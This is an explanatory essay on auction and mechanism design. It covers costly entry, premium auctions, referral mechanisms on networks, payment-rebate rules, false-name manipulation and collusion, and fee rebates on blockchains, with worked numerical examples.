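For example, suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1 and each bidder pays 0.05 to enter. In a second-price auction with four bidders, each gains exactly 0.05 on average before the entry cost, so four enter. Revenue is 0.60, which equals the winner's average value of 0.80 minus four entry costs. With a reserve price of 0.50, four bidders would gain only about 0.04 each, so one would stay away and revenue would fall to 0.53. McAfee and McMillan conclude that the seller should never turn down a bidder who values the item more than she does.

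Paying a fifth bidder to enter doesn't help the seller either. With five bidders, the average gain per bidder falls to 0.033, so each would need a subsidy of 0.017 to cover the entry cost. If the seller paid only the newcomer, one of the others would leave. Subsidizing all five would cost 0.083 but raise revenue by only 0.067. Truthful bidding would still be best in a second-price auction, because the subsidies don't depend on the bids.

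McAfee and McMillan draw the same conclusion about the US Department of Defense, which has paid part of a second firm's costs so that the firm can compete with an existing supplier. In their model, another firm enters without help whenever the competition is worth its cost. If setting up production is expensive enough compared with the differences in firms' costs, having only one supplier is best.

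Levin and Smith (1994) show in *Equilibrium in Auctions with Entry* that potential bidders' entry decisions match the seller's interest when values are private and independent. This is because an additional bidder's average gain equals the average amount by which she raises the winner's value. VCG creates this property by charging each bidder for the effect her presence has on the others.

With rebates, a person can gain more by joining than they add to the winner's value. A fourth person who joins a group with Bailey–Cavallo rebates gains 0.175 on average but raises the winner's value by only 0.05. If anyone could join at a cost of 0.05, 18 people would do so, and their total gain after these costs would be 0.04, compared with 0.52 for a group of five. A group that returns its payments therefore has to control its membership or charge for it.

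The seller in Levin and Smith's model can also lose revenue by having too many potential bidders, even if most of them stay away. Potential bidders can't coordinate who enters, so each decides at random, and sometimes too many come or nobody does. In the example with a cost of 0.05, revenue is 0.60 with exactly four potential bidders, 0.59 with five and about 0.56 with very many, so the seller would do better to invite only four.

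The argument for free entry also fails if the item is worth the same to everybody, as with an oil field whose size is uncertain. After the first bidder, each additional one adds nothing to the item's value and only reduces the others' chance of winning. Too many people enter, and the seller gains by charging an entry fee. Murto and Välimäki (2025), in *Affiliated Common Value Auctions with Costly Entry*, find that people with more favourable information are not always more likely to enter such auctions.

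Limiting entry can also lower the seller's revenue. Moreno and Wooders (2011) give examples in which people's entry costs differ and a larger pool of potential buyers raises revenue. In *Participation, selection and indicative bidding in auctions with costly entry* (2026), people first decide whether to put themselves forward, and the seller can limit how many bid. She earns the most by allowing only two bidders if the entry cost is high enough, and by setting no limit if it is low enough.

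In later work, Bulow and Klemperer find that costly entry also makes ordinary auctions inefficient, because potential buyers must all decide at the same time whether to enter. If they arrive one after another, the later ones can learn from earlier bids whether entry is worth the cost. Sellers may still prefer the auction because the bidders compete directly.

### Paying the runner-up

Sellers in the Netherlands and Belgium have long paid premiums to losing bidders. *The Amsterdam Auction* (Goeree and Offerman, 2002) describes an auction that has been used to sell houses in Amsterdam for centuries. The price rises until only two bidders are left, and that price becomes the minimum for the sealed bids they then submit. In one version, the higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid, and both finalists receive a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the difference between the lower bid and the minimum.

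Truthful bidding is no longer best, because the runner-up's own bid affects her premium. With uniform values between 0 and 1, Goeree and Offerman show that in equilibrium a bidder with value $v$ bids

$$\frac{v+\alpha}{1+\alpha},$$

which is higher than $v$ for everybody except a bidder with the maximum value.

If values lie between 0 and 10 and the fraction is one half, bidders with values 10, 8, 5 and 4 bid 10, 8.67, 6.67 and 6. The first stage stops at 6.67, the winner pays 8.67 and each finalist receives a premium of 1. The seller keeps 6.67, compared with 8 in a second-price auction. On average over all values, she earns 6 in either auction, because the increase in bids exactly covers the premiums.

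The runner-up gains 1 here instead of nothing, but overbidding is risky. If the two best values among the others had been 7.90 and 7.80, she would have won and paid 8.60 for an item worth 8 to her, with a premium of only 0.03.

Premiums help the seller when everyone knows that one bidder is much stronger. Suppose three weak bidders have values between 0 and 10, and a fourth has a value between 15 and 20. In an ordinary ascending auction, the weak bidders can't win and have little reason to bid. Even if they bid up to their values, the price averages 7.50. With a premium, one of them could safely stay in up to 15, because the strong bidder won't leave before then. The others want the premium too, so in equilibrium they all stay until the price reaches 15. The seller then pays no premium and gets 15.

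This requires people to bid at least 5 more than the item could be worth to them and rely on somebody else to outbid them. In the laboratory experiments that Goeree and Offerman (2004) report in *Notes and Comments the Amsterdam Auction*, people did so often enough that the premium auction earned substantially more than ordinary auctions when bidders were very unequal, and only slightly less than Myerson's optimal auction.

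Onderstal (2020), in *Premium auctions in the field*, tested premiums where bidders had no reason to think anyone was stronger than the rest. Three online auctions, each with more than 300 bidders, sold copies of the same framed print. One was a second-price auction. Another, a sealed-bid version of the Amsterdam auction, paid each of the top two bidders half the difference between the second- and third-highest bids. The third paid the runner-up 5 per cent of the price. The seller earned €160 from the second-price auction, €125 from the Amsterdam version and €142.50 from the third.

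One sale of each kind is weak evidence, so Onderstal also used the individual bids to estimate revenues for groups of 5 to 400 people. Neither premium raised average revenue, although revenue varied less in the Amsterdam auction. The bidders may have barely responded to the premiums. About 10 per cent of bidders in each of the second-price and Amsterdam auctions said they had bid more than their value, compared with 7 per cent in the third auction.

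The experiment couldn't show whether premiums attract more bidders, because people chose to take part before they learned the rules. Onderstal cites an argument by the economist Paul Milgrom that premiums bring in weak bidders who would otherwise stay away. This would matter most in auctions with one strong bidder.

### Subsidies during and after the bidding

*Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* (Nelson, Stanick and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who pays people to keep bidding. The price rises in steps, and bidders who want to stay must confirm at each step. On a blockchain, each confirmation costs a transaction fee. Before the auction, the seller announces how much of the fee she will refund at each price.

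A full refund makes people bid as if staying in the auction were free, but it usually costs the seller more than necessary. Nelson and colleagues give a linear program that finds the cheapest refunds that preserve a chosen equilibrium. Even these refunds can cost the seller more than the extra bidding brings in.

In the main example, each of two bidders has a private signal of 0 or 1, and the item is worth the sum of the two signals to both. The price rises from 0 to 2 in steps of one half. If the fee is small enough, the seller earns the most by refunding it only at the last step where bidders can still drop out. The promise of a refund keeps two bidders with high signals in the auction at an earlier step, where they pay their own fees, and some of these auctions end before the refund is due. In a numerical case, sale receipts were 18 per cent lower than with the cheapest refunds that preserve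 the original bidding, but revenue after refunds was 8 per cent higher.

The best timing for refunds depends on the auction. Nelson and colleagues trained simulated bidders in an auction with four participants and compared 625 refund schedules. Refunding half the fee at the second step and a quarter at the third earned about 4 per cent more than refunding only the last decision or refunding nothing.

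Unlike the rebates in earlier sections, these refunds go to bidders who choose to stay. The seller now wants refunds that produce a profitable equilibrium, rather than truthful bidding regardless of what others do. In the two-bidder example, the best refunds make some bidders leave earlier than they would if staying were free.

*Endogenous shareholding auctions* (2026) describes subsidies that keep truthful bidding optimal. The seller runs VCG, then pays each participant a subsidy that depends only on the price that person faced, using the same function for everyone. For a single item, this price is the highest bid among the others, so nobody can change her own subsidy by changing her bid.

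Porter and colleagues' 1-fair rule is one of these subsidies. It bases each payment on the highest bid among the other bidders and can run a deficit. The Bailey–Cavallo rule isn't one because it uses the second-highest bid among the others. For a single item, the auction's revenue can't always cover a subsidy of this kind unless the subsidy sometimes charges people. For example, if one person bids 10 and the rest bid zero, the price is zero, but each loser faced a price of 10 and would be owed whatever the curve gives for 10.

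### Paying for introductions

A seller can also look for new bidders through the people she already knows, but those people have no reason to invite others who would compete with them. Li, Hao and colleagues (2017), in *Mechanism Design in Social Networks*, therefore ask how to make it best for each bidder to bid truthfully and invite all their contacts.

VCG can do this if it treats a person's absence as also removing everyone who could hear of the auction only through her. Suppose the seller knows only the people with values 5 and 4, and the one with value 4 knows the other two:

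| Method | Winner | Winner pays | Inviter receives | Seller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No invitations | 5 | 4 | – | 4 |
| VCG with invitations | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Information diffusion mechanism | 10 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Without the inviter, the best remaining bidder would value the item at 5. Her invitations raise the highest value to 10, and VCG pays her the whole difference. The seller earns less than if he had asked nobody for help. In a long chain of invitations, the seller can lose money. If only the last person in the chain wants the item, at a value of 1, everyone who passed on the invitation receives 1 and the winner pays nothing.

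Li and colleagues' information diffusion mechanism pays less for introductions. It pays each person through whom the invitation had to pass to reach the highest bidder. The payment is only the amount by which that person's passing it on raised the highest bid available without the next person in the chain. In the example, the inviter's contacts raise the second-highest bid to 8, and the best bid without her and her contacts is 5, so she receives 3.

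Each person still does best by bidding truthfully and inviting everyone. If the inviter invited only the person with value 10, the price would be 5 and she would get nothing for her help. If she bid 9 instead of 4, she would win the item herself and pay 5 for something worth 4 to her. Li and colleagues show that the seller never loses money and never earns less than under VCG with invitations.

But the mechanism doesn't always sell to the highest bidder. Suppose instead that the person with value 5 knows the one with value 8, who knows the one with value 10. The person with value 5 would have the highest bid if she invited no one, so she gets the item and pays 4. The invitations then bring the seller no extra revenue. Giving the first person priority ensures that she doesn't lose by telling others about the auction.

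Someone still has to collect the reports and check the payments. *Distributed Mechanism Design in Social Networks* (2023) proposes a version that the buyers can run without a trusted third party.

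## What happens when anyone can join, invite others or use several names?

The rebates work only if the group knows who its members are. Guo assumes a fixed number of bidders and warns that returning the payments is usually a bad idea when anyone can join, because people would join just to collect them.

With bids of 10, 8, 5 and 4, the Bailey–Cavallo rule leaves the members with 8.50. Suppose a fifth person joins who has no use for the item and bids zero. Each rebate is now a fifth of the second-highest other bid instead of a quarter. The table also shows what happens if the newcomer is really the lowest bidder using a second name:

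| Bidder | Four members | An outsider joins | The lowest bidder adds a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.60 | 3.20 |
| Outsider | – | 1.60 | – |
| **Original four** | **8.50** | **7.20** | **8.80** |

The outsider collects 1.60 for nothing, and the original four lose 1.30. If 96 outsiders joined, the four would keep only 2.26, hardly more than the 2 they would have without rebates. The waste would fall from 1.50 to 0.06, so the rule would look nearly perfect by the usual measure.

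### Using several names

Economists and computer scientists call the use of several names by one bidder false-name manipulation, or a Sybil attack. The lowest bidder raises her total rebate from 2 to 3.20 by adding one extra name. With ten names in all, she would collect 6.15 of the 8 that the winner pays.

Other rules have the same weakness. Under the worst-case optimal rule, one extra name raises her rebates from 1.57 to 3.07. Sakurai, Conitzer and colleagues (2009) point out in *False-name-proof redistribution mechanism* that an extra name also helps under Faltings's rule, which leaves out one bidder at random and gives that bidder the proceeds. In the example, a second name raises her chance of being left out from one quarter to two fifths, so her average gain again rises from 2 to 3.20.

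False names also bring back the incentive to overbid. If the runner-up adds a name that bids zero, that name's rebate is a fifth of her own bid of 8, or 1.60. She can raise that rebate to almost 2 by bidding 9.99 under her real name. Each name's rebate still doesn't depend on that name's own bid, but the auctioneer can't tell that two names belong to one person.

Tsuruta, Oka and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal False-name-proof Single-Item Redistribution Mechanisms*, discuss the example of college teams bidding for a tennis court. The college could admit only its own students and staff, but someone who doesn't play might register an invented team, and a real team might split in two. Paying the rebates in tennis equipment would put off people who don't play, but it wouldn't stop a team from splitting, or a member from asking a friend to register and hand over the rebate.

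### Rules that resist false names

A rule is false-name-proof if each person does best by using one name and bidding her true value. Tsuruta and colleagues prove that no efficient false-name-proof rule can pay a loser anything. The result covers rules that use no random draws, never run a deficit, treat people alike, keep participation voluntary and meet two mild conditions on how the winner changes with the bids.

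The proof compares a large auction with an auction between two people. Suppose a rule pays the person with value 4 when the bids are 10, 8, 5 and 4. If only she and the person with value 10 had come, she could have entered the bids of 8 and 5 herself under false names. Those names would have lost, so voluntary participation means they could not have had to pay anything. To remove the temptation, the rule would have to pay her at least as much when there are only two bidders. But with two bidders, an efficient, strategy-proof rule can't pay the loser anything. Under the Bailey–Cavallo rule, this trick would earn her 5.25 across her three names.

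A group that wants some money back despite false names must therefore sometimes leave the item unused. In the rules that Tsuruta and colleagues propose, the number of bidders $k$ determines a reserve price $r_k$ and a rebate $c_k$. If nobody bids at least $r_k$, there is no sale and no rebate. Otherwise the highest bidder wins and each loser receives $c_k$. The winner pays the reserve if she alone reached it, and the second-highest bid minus $c_k$ if someone else did too. Starting from $r_1=c_1=0$, the numbers must satisfy

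$$c_k\le\tfrac12\,c_{k-1}\ \ (k\ge3),\qquad r_k=r_{k-1}+2c_k .$$

Under the first condition, a loser who splits into two names collects no more than before. The second deals with the winner, who could collect two rebates by adding a name that bids exactly the reserve, but the increase in the reserve cancels this gain.

With $c_2=2$, $c_3=1$ and $c_4=0.50$, the reserve for four bidders is 7. On bids of 10, 8, 5 and 4, the winner pays 7.50 and each loser gets 0.50. The bidders keep a total of 4, less than half of what the Bailey–Cavallo rule would leave them if everyone used one name. If the lowest bidder adds a name, each of her two names gets 0.25, so she receives the same 0.50 in total.

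Choosing better numbers hardly helps, because the two conditions imply that $r_k$ is at least $(2^k-2)\,c_k$. The rebates can therefore total at most $\frac{k}{2^k-2}$ of the price, which is the whole price for two bidders, 29 per cent for four and 1 per cent for ten. Tsuruta and colleagues prove that for every false-name-proof rule meeting their assumptions, one of these rules always leaves the bidders at least as well off. So no false-name-proof rule meeting those assumptions can leave the bidders in the example more than 4.29, even if the designer chooses the numbers after seeing the bids.

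For uniform values between 0 and 1, and with the best reserve for each group size, the bidders' average total gains are:

| Bidders | VCG | Best false-name-proof rule | Bailey–Cavallo, one name each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.471 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.373 | 0.583 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.291 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.891 |

False-name-proof rebates almost disappear as the group grows. They also don't keep outsiders away, since a newcomer with no use for the item still collects a rebate and cuts everyone else's by at least half. If all the bids are below the reserve, the group gets nothing.

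Sakurai and colleagues had proposed a rule of this kind five years earlier. In their simulation with five bidders, a reserve of 0.45 worked best. But they paid each bidder a fifth of the reserve, six times the maximum their own conditions allow, so the simulation provides little evidence about rules that resist false names.

When bidders want bundles, false names are a problem even without rebates. Suppose one bidder offers 10 for items A and B together, and another values the pair at 6. Under VCG, the second bidder can bid 12 for A under one name and 12 for B under another, and win both items for nothing. *Worst-case efficiency ratio in false-name-proof combinatorial auction mechanisms* (Iwasaki, Conitzer and colleagues, 2010) shows that the most a false-name-proof auction of $m$ items can guarantee is $\frac{2}{m+1}$ of first-best welfare, which is two-thirds for two items and 18 per cent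 for ten.

### Collusion

Strategy-proofness protects only against manipulation by one person acting alone. In an ordinary second-price auction, the highest bidder can pay the runner-up to bid 5 instead of 8, which lowers the price by 3. This also works with Bailey–Cavallo rebates, but part of the saving then comes from the two lowest bidders, whose rebates each fall from 2 to 1.25. The bidders as a group still gain 1.50, because the second and third bids are now equal and the whole payment is returned to them.

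Rebates also give losers a reason to collude to raise the price. Without rebates, they would gain nothing from a higher price. If the runner-up raises her bid to 9.99, her own rebate stays the same, but the two lowest bidders get almost 2.50 each instead of 2. They could share the extra money with her, at the winner's expense. This collusion is hard to prevent because each bidder's rebate depends on other people's bids, and those people can agree to raise it.

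Protection against false names can make collusion more attractive. In the false-name-proof example above, the three losers get 0.50 each, or 1.50 in total. If they bid under a single name, there are only two bidders, and the three losers get 2 in total.

Mazorra Roig (2023), in *Towards Optimal Prior-Free Permissionless Rebate Mechanisms*, finds the same conflict when a rule divides value that several people create together. No such rule can treat people alike and resist both false names and collusion. If a rule resists false names, the amount it can pay out shrinks exponentially with the number of participants.

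He also shows how people can use false names to exploit the Shapley value, a standard method that pays people their average contribution over every order in which they might have joined. If a profit is impossible without all three people involved, each receives a third. If one of them replaces her part with two equally necessary parts under different names, the profit is divided into four equal shares and she receives two of them, or half the total.

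### Inviting others

Bidders already have a reason not to invite competitors, and rebates give them another, because even newcomers who don't want the item reduce everyone's share. *Redistribution Mechanism on Networks* (Zhang, Zhao and Chen, 2020) gives an example with five people in which one member's rebate rises from 0.60 to 1 if she and another member each fail to pass on an invitation. Using VCG to pay for invitations doesn't solve this, because the payments can exceed the price, as they can when a seller runs the auction.

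Their own mechanism gives larger rebates to people who bring in more bidders. Suppose the organiser knows only the people with values 8, 5 and 4, and the person with value 4 also knows someone with value 10. Each person the organiser knows heads a branch, which includes everyone who can hear of the auction only through that person.

The mechanism first offers the item to the head of the branch that contains the highest bidder, at the highest bid from outside that branch. Here the head values the item at 4 and the price is 8, so she passes it on. The person who values it at 10 is offered the same price and buys it. Each head then receives a share of what the price would have been without her branch, in proportion to the number of people in the branch. If the price rises as the item moves further down, the people at that level share the increase in the same way.

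| Person | Nobody invites the 10 | The 4 invites the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 2 |
| 8 | 4.33 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 2.50 |
| **Total** | **7.33** | **7.75** |

Without the inviter's branch, the price would be 5 whether or not she tells her friend. Inviting him raises her share of this amount from one third to one half. The person with value 8, who would otherwise have won, loses.

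The item doesn't always reach the highest bidder. If the person with value 8 had been the one who knew him, the best bid outside her branch would have been 5, and she would have kept the item and paid 5. Zhang and colleagues prove that no truthful, voluntary mechanism without a deficit can guarantee any fixed share of first-best welfare on every network. An inviter who could have had the item for free is effectively a seller, so the problem is the same as in trade between two people with private values. Their mechanism does at least as well as Cavallo's rule applied only to the people the organiser already knows, if we count only the winner's value.

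In the example, 2.25 of the price of 8 leaves the group. In the larger examples that Zhang and colleagues work through, 1.50 of 17 and 2.20 of 15 are left over. They also state that the leftover approaches zero as more people join, but this requires a further condition. At the first level, the leftover is

$$\frac{\text{people in the two branches with the best bids}}{\text{people in all branches}}\times(\text{second-best branch}-\text{third-best branch}),$$

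where each branch counts at its highest bid. In the example that is $\frac34\times(8-5)$. If the inviter brought in another 96 people who don't want the item, the fraction would rise to 0.99 and the leftover to 2.97. With only two branches, none of the money at this level goes back, however many people they contain. The leftover vanishes only if the organiser knows many people whose branches are all small, or if the best bids in different branches move closer together.

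The mechanism is also easy to exploit with false names, because the rebates depend on a head count. The inviter could add six invented friends who bid zero, and would then head a branch of eight out of ten and collect 4 instead of 2.50.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a related proposal in *Profit Reallocation Mechanisms in Tree-based Data Trading* for data that each buyer can refine and resell to several others. Part of every payment goes to earlier sellers in the chain. A seller who earns from later sales has a reason to charge her own buyer less, so that the data reaches more buyers. In one example, a buyer loses 2 on her purchase but receives 2.50 from a later sale.

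Ma and colleagues prove that sharing payments in this way never prevents a trade that would otherwise happen. If all the money stays among the sellers, average welfare is at least as high as without sharing. These results assume that everybody's data has a positive value and that the value of refined data scales with the value of its source. They apply to an equilibrium in which sellers set prices according to shared beliefs about what buyers will pay. The payments are therefore not strategy-proof rebates, and the theorems don't carry over to an auction among members.

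### Returning fees on a blockchain

A blockchain is a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Space is limited, so users offer fees for it, and whoever assembles the next block of transactions, often called a miner, chooses among the offers. Damle, Padala and Gujar (2024), in *Designing Redistribution Mechanisms for Reducing Transaction Fees in Blockchains*, treat the record as a shared resource and ask how much of the fees could go back to the users. Users can create extra names for almost no money, and the miner can enter bids too.

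In one model of blockchain transaction fees, the miner puts the $n$ highest bids in the block and confirms the top $k$, each of which pays the highest unconfirmed bid. The blockchain has no record of bids outside the block, so it can't pay those users rebates, and they may overbid to get in. Paying rebates only to confirmed users would remove this incentive, but then a truthful rule that treats users alike can't guarantee any rebate. A confirmed user and an unconfirmed one might face the same other bids, and both must then receive the same rebate, which is zero.

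The miner can also eliminate the usual rebates to users. With one slot and bids of 10, 8, 5 and 4, the miner could replace the two lowest bids with bids of zero under false names. The winner would still pay 8, but the two remaining users would get no rebate and the miner's false names would collect 2 each. Damle and colleagues prove that the same problem affects every linear rule that confirms the highest bids, is truthful for users in the block and leaves neither users nor an honest miner with a loss.

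Under their first solution, an honest miner can lose money. Each user in the block receives $k/n$ of the $k$-th highest bid among the others. With one slot ($k=1$), this is Porter and colleagues' rule, which pays $1/n$ of the highest other bid. Confirmed users always get back $k/n$ of what they pay, whatever false bids the miner enters.

But the miner can still inflate the fees. In an example from the paper, the block holds five bids of 100, 100, 10, 4 and 4, and confirms three. An honest miner collects 12, owes rebates of 19.20 and loses 7.20. A dishonest miner adds fake bids of 200 and 100, so the two other confirmed users pay 100 each. The miner returns 60 per cent of that and keeps 80. After the rebate, each user has paid 40, compared with 1.60 if the miner is honest. I would not call that a reduction in fees, although without the rebates the same trick would cost them 100 each.

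The second solution pays each rebate only with probability $\alpha$, using a random draw that the miner can't influence. The guaranteed share becomes $\alpha k/n$ on average. An honest miner breaks even on average if

$$\alpha\le\frac{n}{k+(n-k)\,b_k/b_{k+1}},$$

which is 62.5 per cent in the example. This limit depends on the bids, and it approaches zero as the gap between the last confirmed bid and the next one widens. No fixed probability protects an honest miner in every case.

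### Has anyone used these rebates?

There appears to be no documented case of a group auctioning something among its members and returning the money through strategy-proof rebates. The shared cars, tennis courts and electric-car chargers in the literature are hypothetical examples. The newspaper's advice to quarrelling heirs, to split the proceeds equally, is closer to what people are told to do in practice.

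The nearest working system is probably BuilderNet, which assembles blocks for Ethereum and refunds the people who send it transactions. It bids for the right to add its block, and may bid less than the block is worth and set aside the difference. It divides this money in proportion to each transaction's contribution, which is how much less the best possible block would have been worth without that transaction. The refunds go to real users, and in October 2025 BuilderNet added the option of collecting them later to save on transaction costs.

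The calculation and its aim both resemble those of VCG. According to *gas fee refunds*, the research company Flashbots' documentation for an earlier version, senders get back their whole contribution if the block earns enough, and pay only what they need to beat the competition. If the block earns less, the refunds shrink, and what a sender pays depends on her own offer. The rule treats all transactions from one sender as a unit and has a further "identity constraint" to prevent manipulation.

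Even at their most generous, these refunds only bring the fees down to roughly what VCG would charge, which is where redistribution starts.
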